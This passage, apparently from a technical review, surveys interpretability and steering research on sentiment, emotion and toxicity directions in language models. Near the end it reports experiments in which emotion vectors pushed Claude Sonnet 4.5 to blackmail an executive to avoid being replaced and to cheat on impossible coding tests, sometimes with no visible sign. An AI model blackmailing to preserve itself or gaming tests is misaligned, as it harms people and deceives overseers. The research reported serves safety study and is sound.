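The results are much weaker for real reviews than for the template. On real reviews, the trained direction failed to change the answer nearly half the time. Every template percentage is a multiple of 1/22, so there may have been as few as 22 template cases, and they closely resembled the training sentences. All the figures come from the best layer for each method, which inflates them slightly. For real reviews, the best layers tended to be near the middle of the model, as they were for adverbs in GPT-2.

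The result is also limited to clear cases, because the test used only phrases that Pythia had classified correctly. The effect could be different on reviews that are harder for the model to classify.

In the smallest GPT-2, Tigges and colleagues traced the toy task to nine attention heads. Swapping only the sentiment direction at the adjective and the verb changed the model's answer in 58.3 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent when they swapped the whole activation at those positions. The direction therefore carries much of the information these heads use, but the rest of the activation also contains information about the tone.

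### The dispute over trained directions

DAS flipped three times as many real reviews as the next-best method, perhaps because it was the only one trained to change the output. That training could also have led it to a pathway the model doesn't normally use, an objection Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda raised in 2023.

Suppose one axis of the residual stream, A, is 1 for positive text and −1 for negative text, but no later layer uses it. Another axis, B, strongly affects the output but is zero for all ordinary text. The model determines sentiment by some other route. Swapping the values along A alone between a positive and a negative text doesn't change the output, and neither does swapping along B alone, since B is zero in both texts.

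Now let v lie halfway between the two axes, at (0.71, 0.71). A positive text has the activation (1, 0), with a value of 0.71 along v, and a negative text has (−1, 0), with a value of −0.71. Giving the positive text the negative value changes its activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The later layers respond to the −1 on axis B, and the answer may flip. v would then pass the patching test as a sentiment direction, although the model never uses it to judge sentiment.

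A random control doesn't rule this out, because a random direction would hardly ever combine A and B in this way. Success on new kinds of text doesn't rule it out either, because the combination would work on any text for which A still tracks sentiment.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would consider correct. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and tested their directions. Nanda and Geiger, who were on opposite sides of this dispute, had both worked with Tigges on the sentiment study.

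Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that DAS may overfit or push activations outside their normal range, and include the simpler methods as a check. Logistic regression and the difference of means don't use the model's output, so they can't select a pathway for its effect on that output. They still flip about 17 percent of the real reviews, which is good evidence that sentiment affects the output along roughly this direction. However, the increase from 17 to 53.5 percent depends on DAS alone, so the objection still applies to it.

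DAS also shows some sign of overfitting. It flipped fewer real reviews when it could use more dimensions, with the share falling to 49.0 percent with two dimensions instead of one, and to 39.4 percent with three. The extra dimensions seem to have led it to learn more about the template and less about sentiment. A useful further test would split the trained direction into the part that varies with sentiment in ordinary text and the part that affects the output, then swap each separately. If neither part had any effect alone, the objection would be right.

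### Sentiment stored on commas

Tigges and colleagues ran their ablations on a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, again with real film reviews. They used only reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. The table gives the accuracy after each change.

| What they removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| The DAS direction, at every token and layer | 62% |
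| Random directions, at every token and layer | over 99% |
| The DAS direction, only at commas | 82% |
| Everything specific to each comma | 81% |

Guessing between two possible answers would give about 50 percent accuracy, so ablation removed 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76 percent. The remaining 12 points could come from sentiment that the model stores in other directions, or from an imperfect estimate of the ablated direction.

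Removing the direction only at commas, which are neither positive nor negative themselves, caused an 18-point drop, nearly half of the total loss. The model evidently collects information about the preceding words at the comma and uses it later, which Tigges and colleagues call summarisation.

The last row of the table supports this without relying on a trained direction. Tigges and colleagues replaced each comma's entire activation with the average comma activation, which removes any information that differs between commas. The drop was 19 points, only one more than when they removed just the sentiment direction, so most of what commas contribute to this task seems to lie along that direction.

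They also made up stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of the two feels about a gala invitation. The answer depends on which person has which preference. They froze the model's attention patterns, so that it couldn't attend to other positions instead, and swapped what the attention heads read at selected positions. Swapping at the words before the commas reduced the gap between the scores for "excited" and "nervous" by 38 percent, and swapping only at the commas reduced it by 37 percent.

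Punctuation mattered more when more text followed the stated preference. In a version of the prompts with full stops, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference. Swapping the activations at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping those at the preceding phrases when no text was added, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 extra tokens. Looking for sentiment only on words like "wonderful" and "awful" would miss the sentiment stored at the full stops, and editing only those words' activations might leave it in place.

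### Equal length is not equal disturbance

Ablation studies usually compare their results with those from removing random directions. The comparison is fair only if both removals change the activation by a similar amount, which is easy to overlook because all the directions have length one.

In the two-number example above, h is (2, 1), with a squared length of 5. Removing v = (0.6, 0.8) takes away a component of length 2, which accounts for 4/5 of the squared length. Removing the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), also of length one, takes away a component of length 1, which accounts for 1/5. In a stream of 2,048 numbers, a random direction accounts for only 1/2048 of the squared length on average. Directions found from real activations usually account for more, because the activations vary along them. Removing one may therefore do more damage than removing a random direction just because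 it takes away more of the stream.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports some large ablation effects but doesn't settle this problem. Radwan wrote about 50 short passages for each of nine categories (eight emotions and neutral), averaged the activations within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing this direction at every layer and token lowered sentiment classification accuracy on film reviews by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average.

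Radwan says the random directions are matched in size, but this refers to vector length, and there were only three per model. For Qwen3-8B, Radwan divides the drop by the spread of the three random results and reports an effect of 196 standard deviations. This number means little because the spread comes from three draws.

A more serious problem is that Radwan measured accuracy with a separate classifier, trained on unaltered activations and then applied to the ablated ones, instead of using the models' own answers. If the classifier relies on the direction, removing the direction will lower its accuracy whether or not the language model uses that direction. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to 50.5 percent, no better than guessing, yet adding the same direction to models of the Qwen family had almost no effect on the tone of their output. These results are easier to explain if the ablation mainly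 broke the classifier. Asking the model itself to judge each review would be a better test.

### Eight emotions in two Qwen models

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compared removals that caused equal disturbance and used the model's own answers in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They studied two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, using four positive emotions (joy, love, excitement and gratitude) and four negative ones (sadness, anger, fear and disgust) from GoEmotions, a collection of labelled online comments.

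For each emotion, Khan and colleagues averaged the model's activations on comments with that label and subtracted the mean of the other seven averages. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. Khan and colleagues chose one layer in each model based on how well they could recognise emotions with the directions, without using sentiment labels.

They then trained simple probes to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative from its eight emotion scores. These probes were 88.7 percent accurate in the smaller model and 90.7 percent in the larger one. Probes given the whole activation reached 91.7 and 93.5 percent, while those given seven random dimensions reached only 53 and 54 percent. The seven emotion dimensions therefore contain most of the sentiment information that a probe can read from tweets. On film reviews, probes using the emotion scores were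 about 82 and 79 percent accurate.

The emotion spaces also contain much of an ordinary sentiment direction. Khan and colleagues computed the difference between the average positive and negative texts, and found that 41 to 67 percent of its squared length lay inside the emotion space. The share was about 1 percent or less for random spaces of the same dimension. If removing the emotion space damages sentiment classification, this overlap could fully explain the damage, without any special role for joy or anger.

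Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues combined the emotions into one valence direction, positive minus negative, and added it to the activation at each token of the text, scaled to 5 percent of that activation's length. They measured how much this changed the difference between the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative" (positive minus negative).

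The raw valence direction changed this difference by 0.11 and 0.28 for tweets in the two models, less than the strongest of 50 random directions did. Removing the main component of neutral comments from the emotion directions raised the effect to 0.39 and 1.21, about twice that of the strongest random direction. A change of 1.21 multiplies the odds of "positive" over "negative" by about 3.4. The removed component accounted for over 99 percent of the variation among neutral comments, so it had probably obscured the emotional differences in the raw direction. Wolfe and Caliskan similarly found that a few strong components hid the pleasantness of words in GPT-2.

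Khan and colleagues tested ablation on 600 tweets and 600 film reviews. Removing the whole raw emotion space reduced accuracy on tweets from 87.2 to 77.8 percent in the smaller model and from 87.5 to 77.8 percent in the larger one. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.5 points. But removing the emotion space also changed the activations much more. In the smaller model, it changed them by 4.66 percent of their squared length, compared with 0.77 percent for a random space. In the larger model, the figures were 8.10 and 0.35 percent, a ratio of 23 to 1.

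Khan and colleagues therefore removed only part of the emotion component:

h′ = h − β Q Qᵀ h

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions that span the emotion space, and β is a number between 0 and 1. For each text and each of 50 random spaces, they adjusted β until partially removing the emotion space caused the same disturbance as removing the random space. The extra loss in the table is the loss from the partial removal minus the loss from the random removal.

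| Model and text | Loss from full removal (points) | Extra loss at equal disturbance (points) | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 9.33 | 2.39 | 0.002 |
| 3B, tweets | 9.67 | 1.10 | 0.042 |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 1.50 | 0.66 | 0.298 |
| 3B, film reviews | 4.17 | 0.57 | 0.110 |

Khan and colleagues shrank the emotion removal to the size of the random one, but they didn't test a random removal as large as the full emotion removal. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that most of the nine-point loss on tweets came from disturbance alone.

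The squared length of the change grows with β², so reducing it from 4.66 to 0.77 percent in the smaller model requires a β of about 0.41, and reducing it from 8.10 to 0.35 percent in the larger one requires about 0.21. The matched test therefore removed roughly two-fifths of the emotion component in the smaller model and a fifth in the larger one. To be as disruptive as the full removal, a random space would need around 42 of the stream's 896 dimensions in the smaller model and around 166 of 2,048 in the larger one. Removing such spaces would show how much of the nine-point loss any disturbance of that size would cause.

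Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 3.2 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. These losses are three to four times those from removing random directions that disturbed the model equally, so the emotion directions matter more than random ones. But in the larger model, the extra loss of 1.10 points amounts to fewer than seven of the 600 tweets.

The corrected p-values account for the number of tests. Khan and colleagues made eight comparisons, two for each row of the table, because they also tested emotion directions without the neutral component. If eight independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34 percent. The Holm method guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on.

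The p-values for all four effects on tweets stay below 0.05 after this correction, but none of the four for film reviews does. The evidence for the larger model is borderline even on tweets, because confidence intervals that allow for all eight comparisons include zero. Khan and colleagues had examined the tweet sample earlier in the project, and they treat these results as exploratory. For film reviews, the full and matched removals used different samples, so the two losses in those rows aren't directly comparable.

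The random spaces are also an imperfect control because they are spread evenly over all directions, while real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Khan and colleagues suggest using controls based on the data. One could remove seven directions that separate tweets about sport from tweets about politics. If this did as much damage for the same amount of disturbance, the effect would not be specific to sentiment or emotion.

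They also tested whether the emotion scores contain information that the model's answers don't reflect. They trained a classifier on the model's own preference for "positive" or "negative", then added the eight emotion scores as inputs. For tweets, this raised accuracy from 85.9 to 92.1 percent in the smaller model and from 92.5 to 94.0 percent in the larger one. The smaller Qwen thus contains information about the tone of tweets that its answers don't fully reflect. When they applied the same classifiers to 20,000 Amazon reviews without retraining, the effect of adding the emotion scores ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.6, so what the classifiers learned was partly specific to the kind of text.

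### Good news and bad news at different depths

All these experiments treat positive and negative as opposite ends of one direction. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) argues instead that models process them in different layers. The study covers instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B.

Venkatesh wrote 100 sets of prompts about academic, professional and personal events. In one set, the speaker has just been accepted into a PhD programme, been rejected from it, or received an email about it. Venkatesh ran the neutral prompt (here, the one about the email) through the model, replaced its activations in one layer with those from the good or bad news, and measured how the next-word probabilities changed. Unlike directional patching, this replaces the whole activation, so it can locate information about valence but can't show that the information lies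 along one direction.

The score was the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful" minus that of a second set of words. Good news had its largest effect 53 to 66 percent of the way through the models, and bad news 14 to 27 percent of the way through. This difference in depth was highly significant in all three models, but it was weaker for professional events, where it was not quite significant in the largest model. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" may be easy to recognise early, while good news takes more context to interpret.

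The second set of words is a problem because only "sorry" is a natural response to bad news. The others are "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary" and "received". A low score may therefore mean that the model isn't offering congratulations, which would be just as appropriate for a library visit as for a rejection. Venkatesh tried two other sets, which included words like "unfortunately" and "failed", and the average scores kept the same sign. This check didn't cover the layers at which the effects peaked.

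It's also unclear how Venkatesh identified the peaks. The paper defines a peak as the layer where the replacement changes the score most, and gives "maximum" as the criterion. Bad news should lower the score, so a literal maximum would pick the layer where it lowered the score least. If the code compares absolute sizes, this isn't a problem. Replacing the activations at every token would give essentially the same result in every layer, because the rest of the computation would then match the good- or bad-news run. The difference in depth must therefore depend on which tokens Venkatesh replaced, and the description of the main test doesn't specify them.

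Venkatesh also counted how often good news raised a prompt's score while bad news about the same topic lowered it. This happened in 69, 80 and 85 percent of cases in the three models. Venkatesh compares these figures with a chance level of 50 percent, which is too high. If each score rose or fell at random, such a pair would appear in 25 percent of cases, and a model that responded only to the topic would almost never produce one, because it would move both scores the same way. The result is therefore stronger than Venkatesh claims and rules out a response to the topic alone. The models could still be responding to single words, since "accepted" and "rejected" also have opposite tones.

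As a last test, Venkatesh took the average difference between good and neutral news at the layer where good news had its largest effect, and added it to 50 neutral prompts. The score rose for all the prompts in two models and for 92 percent in the third. Subtracting the direction lowered the score for 70 to 84 percent of the prompts. The direction for bad news, taken from the earlier layers, had a reversed effect in Llama and a weak one in the Qwen models. If bad news had its own direction in the early layers, adding it should have made the output more negative. The experiment supports a usable direction for good news but provides little evidence of a separate one for bad news.

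### No comparable test for profanity

No published experiment seems to have ablated or swapped a direction for swearing in this way. The nearest evidence concerns toxicity. Lee and colleagues subtracted toxic vectors in the last layer, and Goyal and colleagues zeroed several features chosen using a mixed list of swear words and insults. Neither experiment separates profanity from abuse. The sentiment studies measured classifications of reviews and tweets or the probabilities of a few chosen words, so they don't show whether removing sentiment also changes how much a model swears.

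A directional patching test for profanity could use prompt pairs such as "This soup is damn good" and "This soup is very good", along with "damn awful" and "very awful". Researchers would swap the values along a candidate profanity direction between "damn" and "very", then check whether the model becomes more or less likely to swear in the next sentence and whether the sentiment it expresses about the soup stays the same. Swapping the values along the sentiment direction between "damn good" and "damn awful" should change the sentiment but not the likelihood of swearing. Each swap would need a control that disturbs the activations by the same amount, such as a swap along a formality direction, since swearing and informal language usually occur together.

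## Steering tone while the model writes

Removing a sentiment direction shows whether a model relies on it, but it doesn't make the model write more cheerfully. For that, researchers use steering, which adds a multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one token position in a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α sets how strongly to push h and whether to push it along v or against it. The weights don't change, so setting α to zero restores the original model.

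With v = (0.6, 0.8) again, the positive review's activation h = (2, 1) has a value of 2 along v. Steering with α = 3 changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the value to 5. It also raises the negative review's value from −1 to 2. Unlike patching, steering adds the same amount to every text's value, so a text that is already cheerful moves even further along v.

### Building the vector and choosing a layer

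Radford and colleagues did something similar in 2017 when they held the sentiment neuron at a fixed value while their model wrote reviews. For transformers, Alexander Turner and others introduced the method in 2023 as "activation addition". *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes how early vectors came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and how later work used larger sets of contrasting texts. The difference between two words includes everything that distinguishes them, such as how common they are and which words usually follow. Averaging over many texts removes most of these incidental differences, but not those that regularly accompany the tone.

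*Sparse & one-bit sentiment steering vectors for GPT-1* (Keloth, 2026) gives a small worked example using OpenAI's first GPT model, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Keloth ran 200 positive and 200 negative template sentences through the model, recorded the residual stream at the full stop ending each sentence, and took the difference between the two groups' averages. This method, called difference of means, is the simplest of those that Tigges and colleagues compared. In the first six layers, the recordings for positive and negative sentences were almost the same. That fits the finding that sentiment information collects at punctuation marks in language models, since attention needs some layers to move it there.

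The choice of layer also determines the kind of control steering gives. Keloth notes that steering in the last layer is equivalent to a logit bias, which changes each token's score by a fixed amount regardless of the text. Lee and colleagues subtracted toxic vectors in the last layer, which probably worked in much the same way. A vector added earlier passes through the remaining layers, so it can change what the model writes about as well as its word choice. Keloth recommends the tenth of the 12 layers for this.

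Van der Ben and colleagues didn't test their valence directions by steering, so their work leaves open whether a vector from one layer can steer the model when applied at another.

### How many numbers carry the tone

Keloth mainly tested how much of the vector is necessary. Keeping only the 96 largest of its 768 numbers, and rescaling the result to the original strength, preserved 54 to 72 percent of the effect on sentiment. Keeping 12 preserved 29 to 47 percent. Replacing the remaining numbers with their signs, plus or minus one, made no difference.

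A simple rule accounts for most of this. If s is a shortened vector with the same length as v, then

effect of s ≈ cos(s, v) × effect of v

Across 67 variants, the correlation between a variant's cosine with the full vector and the share of the effect it kept was 0.90. The rule also explains Keloth's control, in which 96 coordinates picked at random kept about half as much of the effect as the 96 largest. The largest kept 54 to 72 percent, so the random ones kept about 27 to 36 percent, which is close to their expected cosine with the full vector, about √(96/768) = 0.35.

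So GPT-1 has no small group of coordinates dedicated to sentiment, and the strongest coordinates are ones that vary a lot in general. The rule may also explain why it's hard to steer only one thing. If a politeness vector had a cosine of 0.4 with the sentiment vector, adding it should also produce about 40 percent of the sentiment effect.

The evidence is limited, though. Keloth steered the model for 24 tokens on each of 24 neutral prompts and scored the results with VADER, a program that rates sentiment mainly from a list of scored words. Incoherent text would therefore score as very positive if it contained enough positive words.

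### Why too large a multiple ruins the text

Suppose v is perpendicular to the activation h and has the same length. With α = 3, the sum h + αv is √10 times as long as h. The next layer normalisation rescales the sum, which shrinks the original activation to 1/√10, or 32 percent, of its former size. The later layers then receive nearly the same input at every position, regardless of the text, and the model typically produces repeated words and fragments.

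Researchers therefore usually give the strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, looked for the highest usable strength in seven open models. At each strength, they checked the generated passages for three signs of breakdown: fewer than four words, more than half of all three-word sequences repeated, or fewer than five different words in every 20. At least 75 percent of the passages had to show none of these signs. They then ran the text through the model again without steering and tested whether the model's activations had moved towards the intended tone.

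| Model | Strongest dose (fraction of typical length) | Turn in the activation, if v is perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.15 | 9° |
| OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B | 0.30 | 17° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 31° |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.70 | 35° |

A dose that works well in Mistral would be more than four times the limit in Gemma. The checks are lenient because they detect collapse but not awkward or irrelevant writing, and they allow up to a quarter of the passages to fail.

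Keloth measures the loss of fluency by how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. This measure has the opposite fault, because it counts part of the intended change as damage. A burst of enthusiasm after a neutral prompt is improbable even when it is good English. Having people or another model judge the text's grammar and relevance separately from its tone would avoid both problems.

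### How reliably the tone changes

An average effect is a poor guide to what happens to a particular prompt. If the average sentiment score rises by one point, every prompt could have risen by one point, or three-quarters could have risen by two while the rest fell by two. A method that produced the second result would be a poor way to control a chatbot. Venkatesh's good-news direction is one of the few with figures for separate prompts, but those figures cover a few chosen words, not the tone of whole replies. Results also depend on the model and on how researchers build the vector, as the Qwen experiments by Radwan and by Khan and colleagues showed.

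Berg and Kaiser provide some useful evidence from outside sentiment. As controls, they built vectors for three other contrasts (indoor and outdoor, large and small, fast and slow) and asked each model a question with the two words as possible answers. Seven models, three contrasts and two directions of steering give 42 average effects. In 37 of them, the answer moved the right way. The other five are instructive:

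- Steering Mistral and Gemma towards "indoor" made "indoor" less likely relative to "outdoor". Steering towards "outdoor" did the same, only more strongly.
- In Llama, steering towards "small" changed the gap between the log-probabilities by 8.8 in the right direction, while steering towards "large" changed it by 0.6 in the wrong one.
- In the two Qwen3 models, one contrast each moved the same way under both signs.

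A steering vector can work well in one direction and badly in the other. If adding a vector makes text gloomier, subtracting it may not make text more cheerful, so each direction has to be tested.

The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model to write cheerfully. An instruction needs no access to the activations, and anyone who reads the conversation can see it. Keloth's model, GPT-1, can't provide a fair comparison because OpenAI never trained it to follow instructions. Berg and Kaiser's models do follow instructions, but their study doesn't test one as an alternative to the vector. Neither study shows how much steering adds to a good instruction.

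A proper comparison of steering and prompting would use the same prompts and judges for both, at the same level of fluency, and count the replies whose tone shifts in the wrong direction. It should include conversations in which a user keeps pressing for a different tone, since a vector acts at every token while a model may gradually stop following an instruction. It should also measure the side effects of both methods, since prompts have them too. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work in which models behaved differently when a prompt included an emotional remark about how important the task was to someone's career.

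### Damping neurons that respond to toxic text

Researchers can also reduce toxic language by turning down individual neurons instead of adding a vector. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) does this in models that read both images and text, using a rule from AurA, an earlier method for text-only models.

The procedure starts with labelled toxic and non-toxic examples. For each example, it records a neuron's highest activation at any token. It then computes the neuron's AUROC, a, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic example has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A neuron with no connection to toxicity has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1. While the model writes, the procedure multiplies the activation of every neuron above a chosen threshold by

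λ = 2(1 − a)

| AUROC | Factor λ | Share of the activation removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

This gradual factor only slightly dampens neurons that look toxic by chance. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 2,163 toxic and 2,163 non-toxic examples. At that size, an unrelated neuron's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.009. Among 100,000 unrelated neurons, the highest AUROC would be about 0.54, and the rule would keep 92 percent of that neuron's activation.

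Using a neuron's highest activation across a text's tokens suits profanity, because one swear word in a long comment is enough to produce a high value, which averaging over all tokens would dilute. But longer texts give a neuron more chances to reach a high value, so if the toxic examples were longer than the others, neurons unrelated to toxicity would seem to respond to it.

Damping a neuron is in principle more selective than adding a steering vector, because damping changes little when the neuron is inactive, while the vector affects every token. But a high AUROC only shows that a neuron responds to toxic text, not that it causes the model to produce it. If the neuron helps detect abuse, damping it could even make the model worse at detecting abusive requests that it should refuse.

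Averaged over the models, the reported share of harmful replies fell from 45.0 to 4.5 percent. Wang and colleagues also compare damping with two other methods. One adds a "safety" vector. The other prompts the model to classify its own reply as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, to answer again from a written description of the image. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B in one of two image settings.

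| Topic of the request | No change | Safety vector | Prompt-based method | Damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 40 | 28 | 0 | 4 |
| Sex | 64 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Fraud | 48 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Physical harm | 52 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Political lobbying | 44 | 44 | 16 | 4 |

Damping did much better than the vector on all five topics. Its advantage over prompting is less certain. Every figure here is a multiple of 4 percent, which suggests only 25 replies per topic, so damping and prompting would differ by a single reply for hate speech and fraud. Wang and colleagues report that the model stayed fluent and could still reason about images, and that adding the prompt-based method to damping reduced harmful replies further. In the other image setting, damping alone lowered the rate from 44 to 6 percent, and the two together lowered it to 4 percent.

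None of this isolates profanity, because the test is about harm. A polite, accurate guide to committing fraud counts as harmful, but a harmless joke doesn't necessarily count just because it contains a swear word. The same rule could isolate profanity if the labelled examples differed only in swearing, like the "damn good" and "very good" soup sentences.

### Reversing attention heads

Whole attention heads are another possible target. An attention head adds its output o to the residual stream x. Deleting the head removes o, and reversing its sign subtracts o instead:

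x + o → x − o

Suppose a head directly raises a swear word's score by 1.5. Deleting the head removes that increase. Reversing it lowers the score by 3 from its original value, which divides the odds of the swear word relative to an unaffected word by about 20. This larger reduction could help when several heads promote the same word, because a reversed head can cancel some of what the others add.

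*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) covers the use of specialised attention heads to reduce toxic content. An algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit finds these heads by describing their outputs with as few entries from a dictionary as possible. It picks the entry that best fits all the outputs together, subtracts what that entry explains, and repeats on what is left. If the dictionary consists of the unembedding rows for a list of toxic words, a head whose outputs fit those rows well is a candidate for reversal.

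Counting swear words that aren't on the list would show whether this does more than a word filter. If only the listed words become rarer, the head was mostly adding those words, and banning them would be simpler. If other swear words become rarer too, the head probably contributes to something more general, such as a rude tone. Insults without profanity would need a separate count.

Reversing an attention head also reverses any effects it has that are unrelated to toxicity. If the head sometimes lowers the score of a swear word, for example in a formal letter, the reversed head will raise it there. Lee and colleagues found that MLP layers did the most to promote swearing, so attention heads may mainly carry forward information about earlier swearing, which the MLPs then use.

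### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of what steering changes besides tone used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues built 171 emotion vectors for it with much the same method that van der Ben and colleagues later used, but from 1,200 stories per emotion instead of nine. Each emotion has its own vector, so researchers can compare "sad" with "angry" instead of treating both as negative.

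When these vectors are projected onto the vocabulary, a strong swear word is among the five tokens that the "angry" vector raises most, and among the five that the "happy" and "calm" vectors lower most. The top five for "sad" and "afraid" contain no swear words, although both emotions are unpleasant. This suggests that swearing is linked to anger and agitation more than to negative feeling in general, but five tokens per list is very little evidence.

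Steering experiments support this link. In one test, a user claims that their paintings predict the future, and Claude normally disagrees politely. When steered strongly away from "calm", it swore at the user several times and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. Nobody had built a profanity vector or asked for swearing. A tone vector can evidently change how much a model swears, at least when the steering is strong.

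#### Preferences

To test Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Claude chose one activity from every possible pair, and the researchers used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. They then added an emotion vector at the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged.

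The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, this means Claude would choose a steered activity over one that had scored equally before steering about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Sofroniew and colleagues tested 35 vectors and found that the more closely a vector's activation had tracked Claude's preferences before steering, the more it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85.

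Adding the "blissful" vector to the words for an activity may make the activity itself look more pleasant, as an advertisement would, without putting the model in a good mood. Either way, the model's choice changes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to control tone.

#### Blackmail and cheating

Other experiments placed Claude in situations where it could misbehave. In one, it acts as a company's email assistant and learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another, it has to write a program that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. The table gives the results for one version of the blackmail scenario and for one programming task, which asks for an impossibly fast way to add up a list of numbers. The steering strength was 0.05 times the typical length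 of an activation.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5 to 70 percent as the strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to 0.1. These strengths are below the lowest of Berg and Kaiser's limits, although the models differ and the two teams may add their vectors in different numbers of layers.

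The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model. The released version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone, so the figures don't indicate how often to expect blackmail in practice. They do show that modest steering along an emotion vector can change a model's decision.

A single axis from positive to negative can't account for how steering affected blackmail. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced it. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts. With "angry", blackmail peaked at a low steering strength and then declined, because at higher strengths the model told the whole company about the affair, which doesn't count as blackmail but is no better.

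Checking the tone of the output would also not have reliably revealed the cheating. When Claude cheated under the "desperate" vector, its transcript showed no visible signs of desperation. Steering away from "calm" produced similar cheating, but with capital letters and exclamations.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts influence the model's behaviour in ways that resemble how emotions influence a person's. They say this doesn't show that Claude feels anything. The same vectors respond to the emotions of fictional characters, users and the assistant.

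### Choices after the steering has stopped

In all these tests, the vector was active while the model made its choice or produced its reply. Berg and Kaiser asked whether steering still has an effect after it stops. They built a valence vector for each of their seven models from 448 short first-person passages, half about states such as contentment and relief and half about states such as dread and frustration. As in the Claude study, they removed the main directions of variation in neutral text.

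Each model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. Berg and Kaiser steered the model only during its visits to one of the zones. Afterwards they switched the steering off and asked in which zone it would like to continue. Their measure is the difference between the log-probabilities of the steered zone S and the unsteered zone U:

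m = log p(S) − log p(U)

More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. This is expected because the model's own description of the place as serene or terrifying was in its context when it chose.

#### Separating the words from the hidden trace

Berg and Kaiser used the model's cache to separate the effect of the words from any other effect of steering. For every earlier token, a transformer stores two vectors per attention head, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Steering changes these vectors as well as the words. They ran the finished conversation through the model again without steering, which produced a new cache for the same text. If the choice differed between the two caches, the words couldn't be the reason.

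It did differ, and the difference grew with the dose. In a second experiment, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering, and Berg and Kaiser applied the vector only while the model processed the finished text about one of the zones. In one example, this raised m from 1.78 to 3.53 without changing a word of the conversation, so the odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1.

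The result held up robustly in five of the seven models. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

Berg and Kaiser tested several other explanations:

- **Any disturbance might have this effect.** They added up to 24 random vectors of the same length, which had much smaller effects in most models.
- **Any meaningful vector might have it.** In the five models with a clear effect, the vectors for indoor and outdoor, large and small, and fast and slow did less than valence. Some of them moved the choice the same way under both signs, as if the model avoided steering in general.
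- **The vector might just make the zone's name more likely.** When the question asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed.
- **Steering might damage the memory of the text.** Most models could still repeat the passages accurately. Gemma and Mistral became worse at this with stronger steering, so for them the concern remains.

The avoidance question also affects the count of five out of seven. When Berg and Kaiser combined both questions into one measure, valence had a stronger effect than any of the 24 random vectors in every model. Another random vector would do so in a given model only 4 percent of the time. But in Qwen3-32B the result came entirely from the avoidance question, and in Gemma the effect shrank at the largest doses.

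#### What the model seems to store

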